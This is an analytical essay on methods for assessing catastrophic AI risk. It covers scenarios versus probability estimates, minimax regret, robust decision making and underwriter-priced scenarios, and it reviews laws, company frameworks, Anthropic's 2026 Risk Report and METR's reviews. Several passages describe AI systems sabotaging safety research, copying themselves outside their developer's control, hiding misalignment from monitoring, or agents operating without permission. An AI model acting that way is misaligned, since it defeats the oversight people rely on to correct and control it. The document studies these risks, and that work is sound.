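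News coverage of the nuclear finding has blurred a different distinction, between whether AI could start a nuclear war and whether such a war would kill everyone. ABC News, carrying an Associated Press story from September 2026, reports RAND's conclusion that "at present" AI could not cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of safeguards in the command systems, but that this could change if governments gave AI a role in launch decisions or if an AI gained unauthorised access. The Existential Risk Observatory points out that the team saw deception of leaders and unauthorised control of weapons as serious risks, which fell short of extinction only because a nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. "At present" referred to May 2025, 16 months before the story appeared.

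Headlines can also exaggerate in the other direction. In October 2026 a study in the medical journal *The Lancet* listed 17 global threats to human health. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, reported that two had "extinction potential", and Euronews named one of them in its headline, *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026). "May" can mean merely possible or fairly probable, and the date makes the headline sound like a forecast. Common Dreams' headline, *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026), is equally alarming, but the article's summary adds that the likelihood of both dangers "remains low".

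The RAND study does little to settle the argument over probabilities. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on AI, called this "not unreasonable", though Axios quotes him as saying that anyone who gives such a figure is "just making a wild guess." RAND's result is compatible with both a 10% chance and a one in a million chance. It would have contradicted Hubinger only if the team had shown that extinction was impossible, which they did not.

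Vermeer nevertheless argues against shutting down AI development, on the grounds that people care a great deal about its benefits and should not give them up to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe". That may be right, but it depends partly on how likely the catastrophe is, which his study doesn't estimate. His other recommendations are better supported. He favours fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better surveillance for pandemics, and research on AI safety. The first three would also reduce the danger from hostile people, and safety research would also help against lesser harms that are more certain to occur.

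## Choosing between the two, and combining them

Vermeer's argument against shutting down AI development depends on a probability that his team did not estimate. Analysts can avoid this problem by identifying the decision they are informing before they choose a method.

### Start from the decision

| Decision | Analysis needed | Output | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking national risks | Full risk assessment, with the same period and units for every risk | Likelihood and consequence, each with a range | Records or a tested model for every risk on the list |
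| Setting a limit for releasing an AI model | Full risk assessment of one hazard, with cautious assumptions | Chance that losses exceed the limit | Test results, trials with people and expert judgment |
| Choosing between safeguards | Model of how one harm comes about | Order in which the safeguards rank | Rough estimates, if the order survives changes to them |
| Planning for emergencies | Scenarios with measured consequences | Amounts of fuel, staff and hospital beds | Knowledge of how services fail |
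| Finding neglected dangers | Exploratory scenario analysis | Hazards and routes that nobody was watching | Past incidents, and people from different fields |
| Testing a strategy | Scenarios, with the strategy's losses in each | Conditions in which the strategy fails | Model or judgment of how each option would perform |

Jackson and colleagues point out that a regulator setting a release limit and a company choosing between safeguards may need different models of the same hazard. Any risk model covers only some of the ways things can go wrong, so its total is probably closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. This matters little to a company comparing safeguards, but a great deal to a regulator deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to release.

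Suppose one risk model estimates a company's expected loss from AI-assisted attacks at $40 million a year, and another estimates it at $400 million. In both models, faster software updates would remove a third of the loss and staff training would remove a tenth. If the two measures cost the same, the company can choose the updates over the training without knowing which model is right. But a regulator that limits expected loss to $100 million a year would need to know which model is right to decide whether the company is within the limit.

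Emergency planners can do much of their work without knowing how likely an emergency is. For example, they can calculate how much fuel a hospital's generators would burn in a ten-day blackout using only information about the generators. But when they ask for money to buy the fuel, they need at least a rough likelihood, unless the fuel would be needed in so many different emergencies that the case is obvious.

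If the decision to release an AI model rests on scenarios alone, whoever argues best may win, because it is always possible to write one scenario in which the model causes a disaster and another in which it doesn't. A numerical estimate, however, covers only the hazards that someone thought to include. Murray and colleagues' nine cyber models all involve human attackers, so they could not have revealed the danger of an AI agent tripping a substation during an authorised test.

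### What probabilities add

Suppose a government is choosing between three policies: doing little, hardening defences, and halting the training of the most advanced AI models. It considers three futures, in which AI progress stalls, people misuse AI on a large scale, or people lose control of an AI system. The losses below are invented and include the cost of each policy.

| Policy | Stall | Misuse | Loss of control |
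|---|---|---|---|
| Do little | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Harden defences | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Halt frontier training | 40 | 30 | 20 |

Each policy is best in a different future. One way to choose is to calculate each policy's *regret*, which is how much more it loses in a given future than the best policy for that future. If people lose control of an AI system, for example, the loss is 50 with hardening and 20 with halting, so the regret of hardening is 30.

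| Policy | Stall | Misuse | Loss of control | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do little | 0 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Harden defences | 10 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Halt frontier training | 40 | 10 | 0 | 40 |

A government that wants to minimise its largest possible regret would harden its defences. The statistician Leonard Savage described this rule, *minimax regret*, in 1951. It requires no probabilities, so a government can apply it to the results of an exploratory scenario analysis once someone has estimated the losses.

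The rule gives a very unlikely future as much influence as a likely one, and probabilities correct this. Let *p* be the chance of loss of control, and suppose the other two futures are equally likely. The expected losses are:

Do little: 30(1 − *p*) + 100*p* = 30 + 70*p*

Harden defences: 15(1 − *p*) + 50*p* = 15 + 35*p*

Halt frontier training: 35(1 − *p*) + 20*p* = 35 − 15*p*

Hardening has the lowest expected loss if *p* is below 0.4, and halting has the lowest if *p* is above 0.4. The government therefore only needs to know whether *p* is above or below 0.4. Two experts who put *p* at 0.01 and 0.2 would both recommend hardening.

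The probability of loss of control above which halting becomes the better choice also depends on how likely the other futures are. It would be 25% if a stall were impossible and 50% if misuse were impossible. An official who asks experts only about loss of control therefore lacks some of the estimates needed to decide.

It depends even more on the size of the losses. If all three losses in the loss-of-control column were ten times as large, the switching point would fall from 40% to about 6%, and the experts who put the probability at 1% and 20% would now recommend different policies. The largest regret from hardening would rise to 300, while the largest from halting would stay at 40, so minimax regret would favour halting however small the probability. For a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, the rule nearly always selects the most cautious policy, so it is a poor substitute for an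 argument about likelihood.

#### How the rule can mislead

Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change which policy minimax regret favors. Suppose someone proposes a permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI, with losses of 90 in a stall, 80 under misuse and 5 under loss of control. The ban's largest regret is 90, so the government rejects it. But the best possible result under loss of control is now 5 instead of 20, which raises the largest regret from hardening to 45, while that from halting remains 40. The government would therefore now choose halting over hardening, even though the losses from both policies are unchanged.

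The choice of scenarios matters as much. If the analysts had left out the stall, the largest regret from halting would have been only 10, and halting would have been the clear choice. Leaving out a scenario has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, so a team that avoids probabilities on principle may still be assigning one. The earlier check of removing one scenario at a time would show that the result depends on the stall.

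A government could instead compare the worst losses themselves, which are 100, 50 and 40. Halting is then the best option from the start. Regret and worst loss are both reasonable criteria, and a minister can't use the scenarios to choose between them.

### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed *robust decision making*, a method that applies this reasoning to hundreds or thousands of futures. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, is an early book-length account. Analysts start with a strategy that someone is already considering and use a computer model to test it under many combinations of assumptions. They look for what the failures have in common, change the strategy and test it again. They can wait until late in the process to consider likelihood, and then consider only how likely the conditions are that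 make the strategy fail.

RAND researchers used the method to test a southern California water agency's plan. The plan did badly mainly when three things happened together: rainfall declined, less of the rain soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced the supply of imported water. The agency's managers could then consider whether that combination was likely enough to justify changing the plan, which is much easier than assigning a probability to every possible climate.

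Hydrologists have good models of rivers and reservoirs, but nobody has a comparable model of how society would respond to advanced AI. Simulating ten thousand AI futures might therefore only reproduce the programmers' guesses. A government can still apply the method on a small scale by changing one number at a time in the table of losses.

The choice depends most on two of the loss estimates. Hardening has the smallest maximum regret only while its loss in the loss-of-control scenario stays below 60. Halting would do better than hardening if its loss in the stall scenario fell from 40 to below 30, perhaps because the halt was shorter. The government should therefore study how well hardened defences would hold up against an AI system that nobody controls, and how large the losses from a short halt would be. More research on the losses from misuse would be less useful, since moderate changes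 to those estimates don't alter the choice.

Lempert and colleagues also favour strategies that can change as evidence arrives. Suppose the government hardens its defences now and prepares to halt training if a warning sign appears, and that the resulting loss is 15 in a stall, 22 under misuse and 30 under loss of control. The largest regret falls to 15, half that of hardening alone. But if the warning comes too late, the loss-of-control figure goes back to 50 or more, and the advantage disappears. The strategy therefore depends on a warning sign that appears early enough, and the Canadian workshop ended without choosing any.

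### Joining scenarios to estimates

Jackson and colleagues argue that analysts often write scenarios and make estimates as separate projects, which weakens both. Those making estimates measure whatever they have data on, even if it has little to do with how the harm would come about, and the scenarios can't be used to set a limit.

In *Dark Speculation*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and three co-authors propose an institution that would combine scenario analysis with risk assessment. One team would write detailed stories of AI catastrophes. A separate team of insurance underwriters, whose usual job is to price risks, would estimate how often each story would happen and how much it would cost. They would repeat this many times, and the organisers would add each result to a running total.

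The idea comes from terrorism insurance. The US Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses from precisely described imaginary attacks. In one, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with a light wind from the south-west. Insurers can look up which buildings they cover downwind and how many people work there, which they couldn't do if the scenario were just "a terrorist attack on a city".

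Each round of the proposed process has five steps:

1. The first team writes a story about one catastrophe.
2. The underwriters estimate its frequency and its cost.
3. Meanwhile, they update their estimates for any real events that occur.
4. The organisers combine the estimates for real and imagined events.
5. They publish the story and the new total, and the next round begins.

Each story should include at least one point where someone could have prevented the disaster. In one story, an attacker gets help from an AI system to carry out a chemical attack on the New York subway. A company that monitored for such requests could alert the police. Underwriters can price the story with and without the monitoring, and the difference is an estimate of what the monitoring is worth.

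#### The formal model

Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Each round moves one from the last group into the second. The total loss up to time *t* from one type of catastrophe is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of events so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. If events occur at an average rate of λ a year and cost ξ each on average, the expected yearly loss is λ × ξ.

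For example, suppose that familiar types of AI incidents cost $50 million a year, and the writers add two scenarios. The underwriters estimate that the first would happen once in 100 years and cost $20 billion, which adds $200 million a year, and that the second would happen once in 500 years and cost $50 billion, which adds $100 million a year. The total expected cost is now $350 million a year, and six sevenths of it comes from events that have never happened.

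An analyst who doesn't take part in such an exercise will still think of some of these dangers. If that analyst captures a share π of the imagined losses, the estimate differs from the exercise's total by

(π − 1) × λ × ξ

added up over all the imagined catastrophes. If π is a quarter, the difference is −0.75 × $300 million, or −$225 million, and the analyst's estimate is $125 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues call this difference a bias. They also show that such an analyst underestimates how much losses vary from year to year.

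#### How much the model proves

The model measures the bias against the exercise's own estimate rather than the true losses. It shows that an analyst who imagines fewer disasters will arrive at a lower number, but not that the higher number is more accurate. Suppose the underwriters overestimated the imagined losses fivefold, putting them at $300 million a year when the true figure was $60 million. The true total would be $110 million, and the unimaginative analyst's estimate of $125 million would be much closer to it than the exercise's $350 million.

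Carpenter and colleagues recognise the danger of exaggerated estimates, which they call "hyperanxiety". They propose keeping the two teams apart, so that underwriters who had no part in writing a story can doubt it. This is sensible, because people easily come to believe a future they have imagined in detail. But in the model, the separation works only if the underwriters become more sceptical as the story becomes more extreme. Carpenter and colleagues assume this and report no test of it.

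The model has other simplifying assumptions:

- Each type of catastrophe happens at a constant average rate, regardless of what has happened before. Real attacks often come in clusters, for example after someone publishes a new method.
- The underwriters' errors about the size of losses average out to zero.
- Each round is independent, so the teams learn nothing from earlier ones.
- Decision makers are neutral about risk, and would pay no more than $200 million a year to avoid a one in a hundred chance of losing $20 billion.

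Carpenter and colleagues believe that their main conclusion would still hold if risks were connected. That seems right for the value of imagining more disasters, but less so for the total losses, since a power failure that also stops trains and payments could cause far greater losses than the three failures would separately.

The comparison with terrorism insurance supports only the part of the proposal that has insurers estimate losses. In the Treasury's Atlanta exercise, insurers estimate the losses from a bomb, not the probability that anyone will set it off. Underwriters could probably estimate the damage from a well-described AI disaster reasonably well, since valuing a flooded substation doesn't require a theory of AI. But they have no special knowledge of how often AI systems will escape human control, and would have to rely on the same kinds of experts who disagreed in the surveys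 described earlier.

Publishing the stories also creates a problem, because criminals could learn from them and an AI system working against people could choose an attack that none of them describes. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some stories private, although this would limit how widely experts could share and improve them. They say the best way to find out whether the process has value is to try it. A cheap first trial would be to give the same ten stories to three separate groups of underwriters. If the groups' frequency estimates differed a hundredfold, the exercise could still be useful for pricing damage, but not for producing a total.

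#### Several models instead of one

Participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues moved towards a different way of combining methods, in which several groups build separate risk models and compare the results. People can have more confidence in models that agree despite different assumptions, and can use any disagreement to find which assumption matters.

Weather forecasters combine several models into one forecast, giving more weight to those that have predicted well. They can do this because they can check the models against new weather every day. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, so any weights would be based on opinion. Agreement between models may also mean little if they share experts and data, as the scenario projects described earlier did. For now, comparing models is probably more useful for finding where they disagree than for producing a combined estimate.

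Jackson and colleagues' other suggestion, which is easier to adopt, is that whoever maintains a risk model should keep a list of its assumptions, with the evidence for each, and revise the model when one fails. Scenario writers could use the same list. If an estimate assumes that attackers still need a human expert for a certain step, a writer could describe an attack in which they don't, and the estimators would know to check that assumption next.

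### What the law now requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring both kinds of analysis. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Jackson and colleagues note that companies that sign the safety chapter promise to model systemic risks, by describing how harm could happen, and to estimate them. The estimate can be a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, and can use words instead of numbers, so a company could meet this duty by rating a risk "moderate". The Code calls for "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues find no agreement about what those are. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026.

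California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from AI they use only internally. The law defines how much harm counts as catastrophic, but describes the likelihood only as "foreseeable and material". It neither requires companies to calculate a probability nor sets a maximum acceptable one.

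New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks covering harms such as AI-assisted biological weapons, and to report serious safety incidents. The incident reports may be more valuable for risk assessment than the frameworks, because analysts have so few records of failures and near misses.

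All three let companies decide how much risk is acceptable. SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million when a company breaks its own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The threat of fines gives companies a reason to promise little. The state can check whether a company kept a commitment to halt a release if the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1%, but not whether it kept a promise to take "appropriate" action.

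### What company frameworks contain

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The highest score was 34%, for Anthropic, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies could improve a good deal without developing new practices.

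The two kinds of analysis are still separate in the frameworks. Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or chains of causes. xAI, for example, broke the development of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps. Neither company gave the probability or severity of its scenarios. NVIDIA had a formula that multiplied likelihood, severity and how hard a problem is to observe, and Cohere rated the likelihood and severity of various harms from low to very high, but neither the formula nor the ratings had an apparent link to any scenario.

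The companies' limits had the same gap. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI used more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neither said how likely such an event would have to be before the company stopped. No company defined an acceptable level of risk by combining probability with severity, and almost none described a process for finding dangers outside the usual categories.

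These scores measure what companies promised in writing, and companies may do more or less than they promised. The choice of criteria also affects the ranking. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this assessment but far below it in another. Most of the documents date from 2025 or earlier, and at least Anthropic has revised its framework since.

The reviewers were not entirely independent either. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that came third. They disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether G42 deserved its place. But participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought one organisation should not both help a company and audit it.

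### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) goes well beyond a framework, with 186 pages assessing three main dangers: AI systems that act against the company's intentions, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among the core dangers, even if they are less catastrophic. The omission is also unfortunate because analysts have the most data on cyberattacks.

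The section on misaligned AI systems combines scenarios with estimates. Anthropic first describes eight routes to serious harm, such as an AI system that sabotages safety research or copies itself to computers outside the company's control. It then argues step by step that each part of the risk is low. For example, it judges that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". If a model had this fault, Anthropic thinks it "somewhat likely" that the company would prevent a catastrophe.

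Readers can get very different estimates from phrases like these. A reader who takes "very unlikely" as 5% and "somewhat likely" as 60% gets a 2% chance that the fault exists and that nothing would prevent a resulting catastrophe. Another who takes them as 1% and 75% gets 0.25%, an eighth as much. Giving numerical ranges beside the words would narrow the gap and let outsiders check the arithmetic.

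The argument also depends heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do. Anthropic treats the lack of evidence for serious hidden faults as a sign that there are none, which is reasonable only if its monitoring would have found them. If the models are in fact good at hiding what they do, several of the later claims weaken together, so those claims are not separate safeguards. The report also claims that the eight routes are sufficient, which amounts to estimating that Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row is small. This is probably the hardest claim in the report to support.

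Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" between reports, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It kept automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models now do so well on its best tests that the scores provide little information. Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a more worrying revision. Anthropic disclosed that its filters against help with biological weapons had been off for 11 months in exchanges with contractors, about 133 million in all, and it downgraded its February verdict as a result. The February assessment had assumed more protection than the company had, and no outsider could have discovered this by reading it.

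### What outsiders could check

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed parts of both Anthropic reports. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February edition, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR later published an updated review alongside the original, covering changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

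In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August edition using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test whether its conclusions followed from the evidence but not whether the evidence was right. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, although it removed nothing. This makes a favourable review less informative, because readers can't know whether Anthropic would have let a critical one appear. METR published criticism of the February report, which is some reassurance that Anthropic doesn't simply suppress bad news.

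METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) was based on much greater access. The reviewers saw a private version of the report and extensive internal data. They agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

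These two findings are compatible, because an early warning threshold is useful only if a company reaches it while the risk is still low. But the disagreement shows why a threshold needs a precise definition and its own analysis, since two groups with access to the same data could agree about the danger and still disagree about whether the threshold had been met. Anthropic had also changed the wording of this threshold, and listed the change in its August report. On 10 November, in an amended securities filing, the company said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

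The public can check much less than METR could. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The reviewers could still share their overall conclusions about risk, and they list the types of important evidence they could and could not discuss. They add that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

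| Part of Anthropic's assessment | Type of analysis | What METR could check | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes to harm from misaligned AI | Scenarios | Whether the list seems complete | The same, from the published report |
| Likelihood of hidden misalignment | Estimate in words | The reasoning in the internal report | The reasoning in the published report |
| Risk from automated research | Estimate in words | Reasoning and extensive internal data | METR's conclusions, but little of the key evidence |

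Outsiders can check scenarios more easily than probability estimates, which usually can't be checked without the company's data. Anyone with relevant knowledge can point out a missing route to disaster. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested sharing general findings with the public, and sensitive scenarios and numbers only with trusted technical bodies. They also suggested legal protection for companies that disclose a danger in good faith before fixing it. Without that protection, a company that discovers its filters have been off has a reason not to disclose it.

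Outside reviewers can also do their own assessments instead of commenting on a company's. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study, assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without permission. Because it used one method for all four companies, the results are easier to compare than if each company had written its own report in its own terms.

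Speed is a problem for all of these reviews. METR published its verdict on the July models in November, 16 weeks after the date it covered, and developers had released stronger models in the meantime. Most workshop participants thought analysts should update a risk model when the evidence changes, not only on a fixed schedule. Under that approach, a company would revise the estimate and give the reviewers time to disagree before it releases a much more capable model.
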